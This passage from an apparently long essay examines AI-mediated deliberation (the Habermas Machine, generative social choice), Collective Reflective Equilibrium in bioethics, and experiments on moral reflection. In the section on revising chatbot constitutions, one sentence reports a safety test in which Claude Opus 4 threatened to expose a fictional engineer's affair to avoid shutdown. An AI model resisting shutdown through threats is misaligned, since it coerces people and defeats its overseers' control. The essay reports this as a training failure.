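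| Three main experiments | 1,692 in 349 groups | The first statement and the revision | Participants preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time |
| Critiques withheld | 245 in 50 groups | Revisions drafted with and without the critiques | Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher |
| Opinions only | 372 in 75 groups | Positions before and after reading each other's opinions | Groups were as divided as before |
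| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK | Positions before and after mediation | Groups were less divided |

The result against human mediators attracted the most attention, but it is modest. The mediators were ordinary participants, picked at random from each group, given some training and promised a bonus. Their statements did not go through a critique round, so the experiment compared first drafts. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, and participants tended to prefer longer statements, although they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

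The evidence for the critique round is stronger. People might prefer a revised statement merely because they had worked on it, so the researchers had one set of participants write critiques and then rank statements that the machine had drafted either with or without those critiques. Participants preferred the statements drafted with their critiques, so the critiques themselves had improved the text.

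Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. In the three main experiments, the average score rose by about eight points, as it would if one minority member changed sides in one in five discussions and nobody else moved. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

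The participants who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so exposure to other views cannot explain the effect. But these participants also wrote no critiques and never talked to each other. The experiment shows that mediated statements bring people together more than reading does, but it did not test how they compare with conversation. The cause may not be specific to AI, since an exploratory analysis found that groups converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

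### Minority views

A mediator who wants broad agreement could just write down what most people think. Tessler and colleagues tested for this with software that converts a text into a list of numbers and places it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. Dissenters seem to have objected to the first statement, and the revision moved towards them.

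The measure is rough, since a written opinion's place on the line accounts for only 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own positions. It also measures only which way a text leans, and a dissenter may care more about whether the text includes her argument.

The statements moved towards the minority, but the participants on balance moved towards the majority. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority 20% to 26%. The majority may have had better arguments. But a dissenter who reads a statement that opens with "we believe" also learns where the group stands, and she may adjust her answer for that reason alone, as Sunstein would expect. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which counts against this explanation, though people do not always notice such pressure.

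### The virtual citizens' assembly

For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They were the study's only participants chosen to be representative, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 that way. The 200 met online in 2023 for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts first, but this one did not.

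Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could look for shifts across the whole assembly. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for shifts towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, and opinions on Brexit did not change.

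Separate groups may move in the same direction because they found the same good reasons, or because the model that mediated for all of them was slanted. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups shifted more towards a position when the machine's statements favored it. They found a positive association, but it was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.15). The test doesn't rule out a moderate influence, and they report no control group that answered the nine questions twice without mediation.

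### What participants revise

Participants in a deliberative poll revise their own answers. With the Habermas Machine, they work on a group statement, which the model rewrites. They don't revise the opinions they wrote in the first five minutes, but they do rate their positions on each question before and after the session. These ratings show the convergence within groups.

Participants reported no change in their views after 60.3% of rounds, and said they had moved closer to the group after 30.1%. Yet they chose the group's final statement as the best expression of their current view 66.6% of the time, and their own original opinion 33.3% of the time. So in at least a quarter of all rounds, a participant who reported no change still preferred the group's statement to their own. Some of these participants may have changed their views without noticing. More likely, the model had expressed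 their views better than they had managed to in five minutes, or had added a qualification they were happy to accept.

Proponents can also point to the finding that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later position followed other members' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues infer that a good statement of common ground allows people to shift. That is plausible, but people already inclined to give way would probably also endorse the statement more.

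People can endorse a statement without believing it. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as the things participants accept for the purposes of a conversation "without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs". This is a sensible aim for a committee that needs a text by a deadline. But a text that someone accepts so that the meeting can proceed may not contain any of her considered judgments.

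### Whether this is deliberation

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's design gives humans a secondary role, in which they supply opinions and ratings while the model relates one person's view to another's.

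Ana and her friend could answer each other, but in the Habermas Machine, Ana would write her argument and receive a statement. If the statement left her point out, she could object, but she would not learn whether somebody had an argument against it or the model had dropped it because it predicted that people would rank the statement higher without her point.

Monti argues in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that language models in general cannot take part in discourse on equal terms because they lack the orientation towards understanding that Habermas's ethics requires. This objection is weaker against a mediator than against a participant, since the Habermas Machine has no position of its own to defend and people can reject what it writes. But if the model can't take part in the exchange of reasons and the people never address each other, it is hard to identify any two parties who are deliberating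 together.

Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation. In Volpe's reading, Habermas did not want discussions steered towards agreement. Rewarding predicted endorsement favours statements that leave out whatever would reduce support, including the point people most need to argue about.

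Suppose Ana's group agrees that "a chatbot should set out the considerations on both sides of abortion and leave the decision to the user". Ana endorses this because one system talks to millions of people. Another member endorses it because he thinks no machine should ever give moral advice. Then a parish sets up a chatbot for its three hundred members. Ana doesn't mind if this chatbot gives a verdict, but the other member objects as much as before, so the parish can't use their joint statement to decide whether it should.

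The fact that people agree for different reasons does not by itself discredit their agreement. Rawls's overlapping consensus allows for this, and committee members often sign a text for incompatible reasons. But people who argue face to face may find out where their agreement ends. The critique round is a limited substitute, since Ana could ask for the text to include her reason, and the other member could then reject it in his ranking. Tessler and colleagues also say that a statement can record what a group disagrees about. A mediator that did this routinely would avoid much of the criticism, though fewer people might endorse its statements.

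### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to draft a short list of statements, called a slate, instead of a single statement. People who disagree each find their own view on the slate, which has to satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation.

The condition requires the slate to represent any group that is large enough to deserve a statement and united enough to agree on one. Suppose 100 people discuss abortion and the slate has five statements. Each person is assigned to one statement, and each statement represents 20 people. The condition fails if 20 or more people would all rate some other possible statement above a certain level, but each of them is assigned to a statement they rate below that level.

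Suppose that 60 of the 100 people want abortion to be legal, 20 want to ban it and 20 are in between. Five statements in favor of legal abortion would leave the other two groups unrepresented. Two statements for legal abortion, two for a ban and one in between would underrepresent the supporters of legal abortion. Only 40 of the 60 can be assigned to the two statements they like, and the remaining 20 are enough to deserve a third. The slate should have three statements for legal abortion, one for a ban and one in between. A view that only 15 people hold is not guaranteed a statement.

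The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. The model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly. Formally, it maximises the lowest rating among the 20 who like the statement best.
2. The statement joins the slate, and those 20 people drop out.
3. The model repeats the search among the remaining 80, then 60, and so on until the slate is full.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the condition, provided that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls their method the only one so far with a verifiable guarantee of representation. Real models don't meet this standard. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings on a seven-point scale were off by 0.93 points on average. For high-stakes uses, Fish and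 colleagues therefore suggest a check in which participants vote on each other's statements and reject the slate if any statement reveals a neglected group.

The researchers tried the method in August 2024. One hundred Americans wrote about abortion for a median of 26 minutes, and the software produced five statements, three clearly for abortion rights, one clearly against and one in between. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. When the researchers assigned these people to the statements, 20 to each, 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

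A simpler method came close to that figure. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked it for five statements in a single prompt, without the voting theory, and 78 people gave the result one of the top two ratings. The researchers also checked both slates for neglected groups. The largest had five members on their own slate and nine on the simpler one, both well below the 20 that would violate the condition. The theory's main contribution is a standard that anyone can use to criticize a slate, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

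In the sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the model makes more mistakes. They also limited the total number of words in the slate. If nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would mislead a reader, so their rule gives the majority nine tenths of the space.

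### Since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments with the Habermas Machine, and its developers still describe its uses as future possibilities. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues suggested school boards and neighbourhood associations as practical places to start. They had tested groups of up to five. For a thousand people, they proposed having the machine find common ground first at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. They warned that larger groups might get short, bland statements, and that people with something at stake could misreport their opinions to shift the statement towards their own preferences.

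Chinchilla is several generations old. A current model would very likely write better prose, but the system also has to predict what each participant would endorse. In the original study, the specialised model did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, so greater general ability may not be enough.

Among later projects, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies social choice to each word fragment as the model writes a statement, instead of choosing among finished drafts. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in a mediated discussion still have to read, write and come back. This would save people time, but a representative can change its position without the person reconsidering the issue.

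Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, uses AI to prepare people for a discussion they hold themselves. In an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups, some participants first thought the question over with a chatbot instructed not to direct them. Their groups then deliberated better than groups without this preparation, scoring 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discourse quality. They also did better than groups whose members had reflected unaided. The effect is fairly small, but because participants talk to each other, the design avoids the complaint that they only respond to a text.

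Many people may not want AI involved in deliberation at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 Germans that found them less willing to join deliberation if AI facilitated it. However, they were judging the idea without having seen what such a system writes.

### Group statements and the six conditions

The Habermas Machine does little to screen judgments. The researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, but gave participants no briefing. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system assumes people are already informed. Fifteen minutes per question is also short, though participants in the assembly came back for new questions each week. Fish and colleagues allowed more time and asked better preliminary questions, including what people's opinions were based on and where they felt uncertain. Answering such questions is close to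 the first steps of Rawls's method.

In the Habermas Machine, participants see counterarguments only after the model has blended them into a statement meant to please everyone. This probably makes the counterarguments easier to accept but also easier to overlook. In the trial of generative social choice, participants rated five example statements, some of which they presumably rejected, but nobody challenged the participants' own views.

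The Habermas Machine lets people revise their positions and records the result, unlike the votes and the moral graph. It records only a rating, which can show that someone moved from "disagree" to "neutral" but not which argument persuaded her. The first 100 participants in the generative social choice trial never saw the slate that the software made from their answers, so they could not revise their positions in response to it.

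Any coherence in a group statement comes from the model. A participant can endorse the statement without checking it against her other beliefs, and she may endorse a conflicting one twenty minutes later.

The five members of a group come closer to sharing a position than the participants in any earlier procedure, because each of them has read, criticised and ranked the same paragraph. In the citizens' assembly, though, each group had its own paragraph, and nobody combined them into one for all 200 people to accept or reject. A slate from generative social choice covers a larger population, but it describes how that population is divided.

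## The case for expert reflection on public attitudes

A government can learn from a slate of five statements how its citizens divide over abortion, but it still has to decide what to put in its law. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose that policymakers and their advisers make that decision by a method adapted from Rawls. These deliberators would give weight to public attitudes as evidence about what a policy should be, but could overrule them where no good moral argument supports them.

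### Neither binding nor worthless

Savulescu and colleagues object to programming cars to do what most visitors to the Moral Machine preferred, because they think popularity is a poor guide. The website never asked visitors whether they would save members of their own ethnic group first, but smaller studies have found that many people put compatriots ahead of foreigners and that some discriminate by race. Carmakers should not build these preferences into their cars, however many people share them.

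At the other extreme, the philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine's work "useless" and thinks moral reasoning alone should settle how self-driving cars behave. But moral theories conflict. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, a utilitarian would divert it to a track where it would kill one, some deontologists would forbid this, and a strict egalitarian would toss a coin. Theories also rest partly on the intuitions of the philosophers who devised them, and experiments suggest that philosophers' intuitions change with the wording of a question much as other people's do. Ignoring the public would therefore replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Savulescu and colleagues add that public support makes a policy more legitimate in a democracy, and that an intuition deserves some credence if many cultures share it and nobody has traced it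 to a bias.

They also reject letting each buyer choose. In an earlier survey, 76% of participants said a car should save the most lives. When asked what they would buy, participants gave 50 points out of 100 to a car that protects its own passengers and 19 to one that would sacrifice them.

### From attitudes to policy

CREP has five stages:

1. Collect public attitudes through surveys, focus groups or citizens' juries.
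2. Screen them. The organisers discard answers that depend on wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood. They also check that the sample is representative, and that people understood the question and had time to think.
3. Test the remaining attitudes against several ethical theories, along with relevant principles and professional guidelines.
4. Deliberate, first among citizens where this is feasible, and then among policymakers and experts.
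5. Issue a policy, which remains subject to the democratic process.

The test rules out any preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. A preference gains support with each theory that agrees with it, because a policy with several justifications can be justified to more people.

Savulescu and colleagues summarise the differences from Rawls's method in a table, which runs roughly as follows:

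| | Rawls's method as usually practised | CREP |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberators | Competent judges, in practice mostly professional ethicists | Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientific and medical experts, citizens |
| Intuitions | One judge's own | Those of the general public or a citizens' jury |
| Theories | Mainly those the judge already accepts | Theories, principles and guidelines, especially those that are widely shared or best justified |
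| Output | Justified judgments about cases, and revised principles | A justified policy for the democratic process |
| Iteration | Repeated | Limited |

The last row matters most because it shows that in CREP, unlike in Rawls's method, a popular intuition that utilitarianism can't accommodate doesn't lead anyone to revise utilitarianism. Savulescu and colleagues want a usable policy rather than a way to settle disputes between theories, which is sensible when a ministry has a deadline. But this means the third stage works more by filtering intuitions through the theories than by revising each in light of the other.

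### Four preferences and three theories

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate the method with three preferences from the Moral Machine, for saving the greater number, the young and women. They add a fourth from a survey about intensive care for newborns, in which people favoured infants without disabilities over those with even mild ones.

They then consult three theories. On the Kantian view, nobody may trade one person's rights for the good of others. They see this view in a German government commission's report on automated driving, which prohibits any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental constitution. Utilitarians would maximise well-being. Contractualists ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which person in the accident they would be. If the car must kill either five pedestrians or one passenger, a rule of saving the greater number gives each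 person behind the veil a five in six chance of surviving, while a coin toss gives each a one in two chance.

| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | Rejects | Supports | Supports | Survives |
| The young | Rejects | Supports | Supports, at least for large differences in age | Open, perhaps for large differences only |
| Women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Drops out |
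| The non-disabled | Rejects | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Supports only for very severe disability | Open, perhaps for extreme cases only |

CREP keeps the preference for saving more people because two theories and a very large majority support it. In the intensive care survey, 107 of 109 people chose to save five over one. CREP rejects the preference for saving women because none of the theories can justify it. Most people could reach that result without a procedure, but it shows that CREP can overrule a public preference for a stated reason, which a voting rule cannot do.

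The method also gives some guidance on the open cases. On age, a car might save a ten-year-old over an eighty-year-old but treat a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old alike. On disability, the first step is to settle the factual question of how well disabled people's lives go. Many people assume they go badly, but disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives.

### Screening

Savulescu and colleagues screened the Moral Machine data too leniently. They acknowledge that most visitors were young men but are reassured that the others answered similarly, although all of them had chosen to play. They also note that visitors gave the same answers to pictures as to written descriptions, and conclude that the answers are close enough to considered judgments. The match shows only that the answers did not depend on the format. Ana would have ticked "never" on her first evening with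 or without a picture beside the question about chatbots and abortion. Savulescu and colleagues themselves say that participants should have ample time and encouragement to reflect, which a website that collects thirteen clicks does not provide.

Screening can also decide a moral question before anyone applies the moral theories. That is harmless if an answer depends only on the victim's skin colour, but not if it depends on disability, because whoever does the screening then has to take a side. Savulescu and colleagues say that people who regard disability as a mere difference might screen out the preference for the non-disabled as prejudice, while others would let it through to the third stage.

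Savulescu and colleagues would also use what people do to correct what they say. In a survey, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The two groups may differ, since women who would continue the pregnancy anyway have less reason to seek a diagnosis. Behaviour also isn't always closer to a person's considered judgment. Savulescu and colleagues want the law to override people's preference for buying cars that protect their own passengers. They are probably right, but in that case they trust what people say is right over what people would do.

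### Choosing and counting theories

The organisers could use the theories that are popular with the public or those that moral philosophers take seriously. Savulescu and colleagues favour the philosophers' theories, but warn that using theories unrelated to public opinion would make the policy less legitimate.

The choice affects the result. Harris holds that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim to rescue, at least until old age. His view, like Kant's, implies tossing a coin between saving one person and saving five. If a committee counts his theory separately, two theories support saving the greater number and two oppose it. If the committee treats his view as a version of Kant's, the count remains two to one in favour. The example of the Chinese restaurant with two floors raised the same difficulty for voting.

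The theories in favour may not be independent either. In the intensive care survey, people made the same choices in two scenarios whether the question was put in utilitarian terms or from behind a veil of ignorance. Another study found that choices behind the veil closely match utilitarian ones. Savulescu and colleagues mention both findings, but when two theories nearly always agree, support from both is little stronger as evidence than support from one.

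Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for cases where some theories support a popular intuition and others oppose it. Three of the four preferences in their own example are like this, as are probably most questions that reach an ethics committee. They suggest giving more weight to theories that fit public opinion. A popular preference could then count twice, once on its own and again through the theory that supports it. Daniels introduced his independence constraint to exclude this kind of support. A committee could respect the constraint by weighting each theory by how well it fits the public's judgments on other subjects.

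A later example shows how much freedom the analyst has in choosing theories. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), Savulescu considers a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years if treated. The public favours the younger patient. Utilitarianism does not, because the benefit is equal, and neither does Harris, who treats everyone below about 70 alike. Savulescu then appeals to desert, suggesting in a sketch rather than a proof that the younger patient deserves more because she has had less life. But if an analyst can keep looking for a theory that supports the public's view, few popular preferences will be rejected. A committee could prevent this by fixing its list of theories before it sees the survey.

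### Algorithms for ventilators and vaccines

The same paper describes "algorithmic bioethics", which turns the values behind a policy into a decision tree. Savulescu helped write one for allocating ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its compulsory first step is to consider how much a ventilator would raise a patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. Treating ten patients with an 80% chance saves eight people, whereas treating ten with a 20% chance saves two. In six weeks, one ventilator can treat three patients who need it for two weeks each, or one patient who needs it the whole time. If there are still too few ventilators, a hospital can add further steps, such as a lottery or priority for the young.

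Savulescu and his co-authors made the first step compulsory because saving more people was the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine data and seemed the least controversial. They also surveyed the public extensively about ventilators and intensive care. But Savulescu says they did not try to make public values and ethical theories cohere, so the method's best-known application left out the search for reflective equilibrium.

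Savulescu himself chose the four considerations in his decision tree for compulsory vaccination: how grave the emergency is, whether the vaccine is safe and effective, whether coercion achieves more than milder measures, and whether its burdens are proportionate. He concluded that only people over 65 should have to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Anyone who disagrees can see which step to change, which is the advantage Conitzer and colleagues claimed for explicit voting rules. But one person's reflection can produce a clear decision tree as easily as the public's can.

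The 2025 paper is closer to Rawls in one respect, because it lets the deliberators modify theories as well as intuitions. Savulescu concedes it isn't clear how they should decide which to modify. Rawls had no rule for this either, but Ana could consult her own convictions about which belief to give up. An official who reflects on other people's judgments has to decide for them which of their convictions matter most.

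### Referendums and the Singapore programme

Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare CREP with referendums on whether patients' responsibility for their illness should affect their treatment. A referendum might offer a yes-or-no vote on whether smokers should wait longer for surgery. Researchers using CREP could discover that many people would say yes only if the smoker had been offered help to quit, and could record why. Tsiakiri and colleagues conclude that CREP can provide stronger "substantive" legitimacy because it takes account of people's reasons, screens for prejudice and accommodates disagreement.

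A yes or no does convey very little. But a referendum lets every voter accept or reject a definite proposal, usually after a campaign in which she hears both sides. CREP does not guarantee that she will decide on a proposal or hear both sides. It could, however, produce a proposal for voters to decide on in a referendum.

The largest effort to develop the method is in Singapore. According to NUS's *Collective Reflective Equilibrium and Algorithmic Bioethics in Medical Ethics*, the National University of Singapore is providing S$2 million for a programme under Savulescu from November 2022 to the end of October 2026. A related project, which SSRC's *CREPSING* lists as ongoing, received a Social Science Research Thematic Grant in 2023 to design policies for new technologies. According to NUS's public summary (2024), the researchers want to learn which values, such as privacy, fairness, safety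 and responsibility, matter to Singaporeans when it comes to gene technologies, and how these change with the situation.

Singapore is a good place to test whether the chosen theories suit other cultures. The three theories in the driverless car example all come from European and American philosophy, and Moral Machine visitors from East Asian countries had a much weaker preference for saving the young. It is worrying, though, that NUS describes the programme as screening public values for "alignment with fundamental theories" as well as for prejudice and inconsistency. If the screen removes whatever conflicts with the theories, the remaining values will automatically cohere with them.

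### Revising a chatbot's constitution

The philosopher Matthew Brophy (2025) applies similar ideas to language models in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*. He argues that AI developers have arrived at something like Rawls's method without intending to. A model first learns from text full of contradictory moral opinions, which he compares to a person's unexamined intuitions. Human feedback then filters these into something like considered judgments. Developers also write principles, test the model and adjust it.

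In his view, the resemblance is incomplete because constitutions such as Anthropic's have been fixed texts that shape the model's behaviour without being open to revision in return. He proposes a cycle with four phases:

1. Draft principles from expert advice, public input such as the Polis vote, and existing legal and ethical documents.
2. Ask varied groups of people to judge what an AI system should do in particular scenarios, and compare their judgments with the draft.
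3. Examine both in the light of ethical theories, law, moral psychology and research on bias.
4. Where they conflict, revise the principles, the reading of the judgments or the use of the theories, and repeat as new cases arise.

This is closer to Rawls's method than CREP is, because revision is ongoing and goes in both directions. OpenAI has done part of this by comparing its Model Spec with people's rankings of particular answers and then changing some of the Spec.

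Brophy's mapping is less convincing. He lists draft constitutional principles among the considered judgments, finished ones among the moral principles, and the constitution again among the background theories. But if one document fills all three roles, its parts can't give each other the independent support that Daniels required.

He also describes two different problems as a loss of equilibrium. In a safety test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. The model had failed to follow its principles, so the remedy was better training, and nobody concluded that the principle against harm needed revising. Reflective equilibrium concerns the other problem, in which people judge an answer wrong even though it follows the constitution perfectly.

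Brophy is clear that the designers do the reflecting, not the model, whose "judgments" are outputs and not beliefs. The public contributes opinions in the first two phases, and he wants later revisions to include a wide range of people. But unless those people take part in the fourth phase, the company reaches the equilibrium, using the public's opinions as part of its material.

### Whose equilibrium it is

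*A systematic review of empirical bioethics methodologies* separates "consultative" methods, in which researchers gather people's views and do the reasoning themselves, from "dialogical" ones, in which participants share in the reasoning. CREP could be dialogical if citizens' juries did much of the reasoning, but in practice it has been consultative. The driverless car example and the ventilator algorithm relied on surveys. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes an application to trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also relied on surveys, one of experts and one of UK citizens, both conducted online.

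Suppose a ministry used CREP to regulate what chatbots may say about abortion. Ana's survey answer was "never". The deliberators might decide that chatbots should set out both sides and withhold a verdict, the view Ana herself reached on reflection. But if she had not yet reflected, she would learn from the news that the ministry had rejected her answer. She would be like Lafont's outsider, who has not heard the arguments that changed the participants' minds, except that the deliberators could reach this decision without any citizen changing their mind.

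Savulescu and colleagues reply that policymakers act as expert representatives who seek coherence between "our" intuitions and "our" principles, and that small groups have to work out the details of complex policies. This is a good defence of policymakers' authority, since legislators and judges also act for people who have not studied the question. But it doesn't show that the public holds the resulting view, or would hold it after reflection.

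Adding a citizens' jury would help to a limited extent. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* argues that most such groups are too small to show what the majority would accept after deliberating. It cites a citizens' assembly in British Columbia that deliberated for 11 months and recommended a new electoral system, which then failed at a referendum. The example is weaker than it sounds, because a majority voted for the proposal but it needed 60% to pass.

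Gregg, a political theorist, would claim less for the outcome. He thinks bioethical decisions can be procedurally legitimate but not "correct", and he would seek that legitimacy by combining expert committees with deliberative democracy. His experts would not have to show that the major theories converge, but his procedure would require citizens to deliberate, whereas CREP includes their deliberation only where feasible.

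### Who meets the six conditions

CREP divides reflection between survey respondents and policymakers, so for most conditions, whether CREP meets them depends on which group one considers. It makes screening a formal stage, which none of the votes, interviews or discussions did, though its screening of the Moral Machine was lenient. Policymakers can spend weeks on a question that a survey respondent answers in seconds. They also have to consider conflicting theories, while the respondent may never meet an objection to her answer.

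The deliberators can revise a public preference by discarding it or limiting it to extreme cases, but nobody asks the people who expressed it whether they would now do the same. CREP aims for more coherence than the other procedures because it explicitly compares judgments with principles. It achieves less coherence than Rawls's method would, because the theories never change in the 2021 version.

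Savulescu and colleagues claim to meet the condition of sharing by appealing to Rawls's overlapping consensus. But Rawls meant agreement among citizens, while CREP establishes agreement among theories, and many citizens hold none of those theories. To find out how far citizens agree, the organisers could send the draft policy back to the people they surveyed, with the arguments on both sides, and ask whether they accept it.

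## Whether time and counterarguments change moral judgments

If reflection rarely changes what people say about moral questions, a quick survey loses little by leaving it out. Sending a draft policy back to thousands of people with arguments on both sides takes months and money, which a ministry would waste if hardly anyone changed their answer. The same is true of holding a weekend of discussion, or of letting people sleep on the questions before a second questionnaire.

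The case for slow procedures depends on how many of people's first answers would survive a challenge. Reflective equilibrium doesn't require anyone to change her mind, so a defender of these procedures could reply that the test matters whether or not first answers pass it. But an organiser who knew that nearly all of them would pass could reasonably skip the test, just as a factory that almost never finds a faulty kettle can reasonably stop testing kettles. How many first answers survive is an empirical question, and psychologists and philosophers have run many experiments on it.

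### Change, stability and coherence

These experiments measure different things, which are easy to confuse.

- Change: does a person answer differently after reflecting than she would have without it? To find out, researchers ask her twice or compare her with people who did not reflect.
- Stability: does she give the same answer again when nothing relevant is different, for instance on another day or after the same cases in another order?
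- Coherence: does her answer fit her other commitments, and do some of them support others? Researchers have to ask about principles as well as cases.

An eloquent story may change someone's answer for only one evening. Stable judgments can also conflict, as Ana's first two judgments about chatbots did for days. A person may also be coherent by accident, because she adopts whatever principle suits the case she has just judged.

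Reflective equilibrium requires coherence, and a considered judgment has to be reasonably stable. Change is a common sign that someone has been working toward coherence and stability, but it isn't a requirement. Most of the experiments measure change because it is the easiest of the three to measure.

### Two minutes to think

The best-known evidence that time matters comes from two experiments that Paxton, Ungar and Greene published in 2012. In one, participants read either a strong or a weak argument that a morally controversial act was acceptable, and some had extra time to think it over. According to Sykora's *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, a Czech account of the study, only those of the 142 participants who had extra time responded to the strength of the argument.

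The result would strongly support slow procedures, because it suggests that a short pause lets good arguments work and bad ones fail, but it comes from only 142 people, about 35 in each of four conditions. Larger samples have not confirmed it. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, 347 in the first and 717 in the second. Students read about a sexual relationship between consenting adult siblings and a strong or weak argument defending it, then had either no time or two minutes to reflect. In the first replication, neither the time nor the quality of the argument made a difference. In the second, a strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students who had time to think.

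The other 2012 experiment tried to put people in a reflective frame of mind. Its tool was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short sums with tempting wrong answers. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, not ten. Some participants did the sums before judging three dilemmas and others did them afterwards. In one dilemma, a submarine captain can save his crew's oxygen by shooting a sailor who is already dying. Participants rated such acts from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, gives the average ratings from the original and from two attempts to repeat it:

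| | Sums first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 3.54 | 3.66 |

The original difference was 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect that only just reached statistical significance. Neither later difference is statistically significant. Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with another dilemma, though that comparison seems to have included fewer than twenty people. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the 2012 study. Its list probably overlaps with Pereira's, so there are probably fewer than four separate failures, but the original result now has little support.

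### Four ways of making people think harder

Two minutes or a few sums may be too weak a treatment. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried four others: they made people wait before answering, paid them, asked them to justify their answers, or primed them to think analytically. They also used a questionnaire to measure whether participants generally prefer careful analysis to intuition. The researchers concluded that "nothing mattered": across five studies with more than 1,800 people, participants made the same judgments as people who answered in the ordinary way.

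The cases were about knowledge and reference, not morality. In one type, a person believes something for a good reason but is right only by luck, as when she reads the correct time off a stopped clock, and the question is whether she knows it. People may care less about such questions than about abortion, and have fewer commitments that a hasty answer could contradict. Still, the result should lower expectations for procedures that ask people to write down their reasons, as OpenAI's did.

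Kneer and colleagues tested what they call thin reflection, meaning attention, focus and mental effort. Some philosophers require more than this before they count a judgment as reflective. Antti Kauppinen, for example, wants a researcher to go through a person's answers with her, vary the examples and draw out what her answers imply. Kneer and colleagues reply that philosophers seldom meet such standards themselves. They also object to defining reflection in a way that rules out any experiment on it, because they don't think a dispute can be won by stipulation.

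That is a good answer to someone who raises the standard only after the evidence goes against them. It is a weaker answer to reflective equilibrium, because Rawls asked for criticism and open discussion from the start, and an experiment can include both. These studies are therefore strong evidence against the idea that time alone improves moral judgments, but they don't show what happens when a person spends that time considering an objection.

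An answer that survives harder thinking may also have been right, or at least have been what the person really thinks. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) examines why people are more willing to say that someone knew about a side effect of his action when the effect was harmful than when it was helpful. One explanation is that they make a mistake in the harmful case. The paper reports three experiments designed to reduce mistakes, for instance by showing both cases at once, and uses the results to challenge that explanation. If the challenge succeeds, a quick survey of such judgments would not be picking up careless errors, which strengthens the case for quick surveys.

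### Reasons against, and one awkward case

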